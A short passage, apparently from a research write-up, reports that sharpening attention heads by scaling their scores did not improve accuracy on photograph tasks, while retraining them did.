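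Sharpening the heads' attention did not help as retraining them did. Zhang multiplied their scores by 1.5 or 2, which lowers entropy without changing the ranking of tokens for given inputs, and accuracy did not improve on either task with photographs. The heads needed to learn which points matched, but sharpening only adds weight to the tokens they already score highest.
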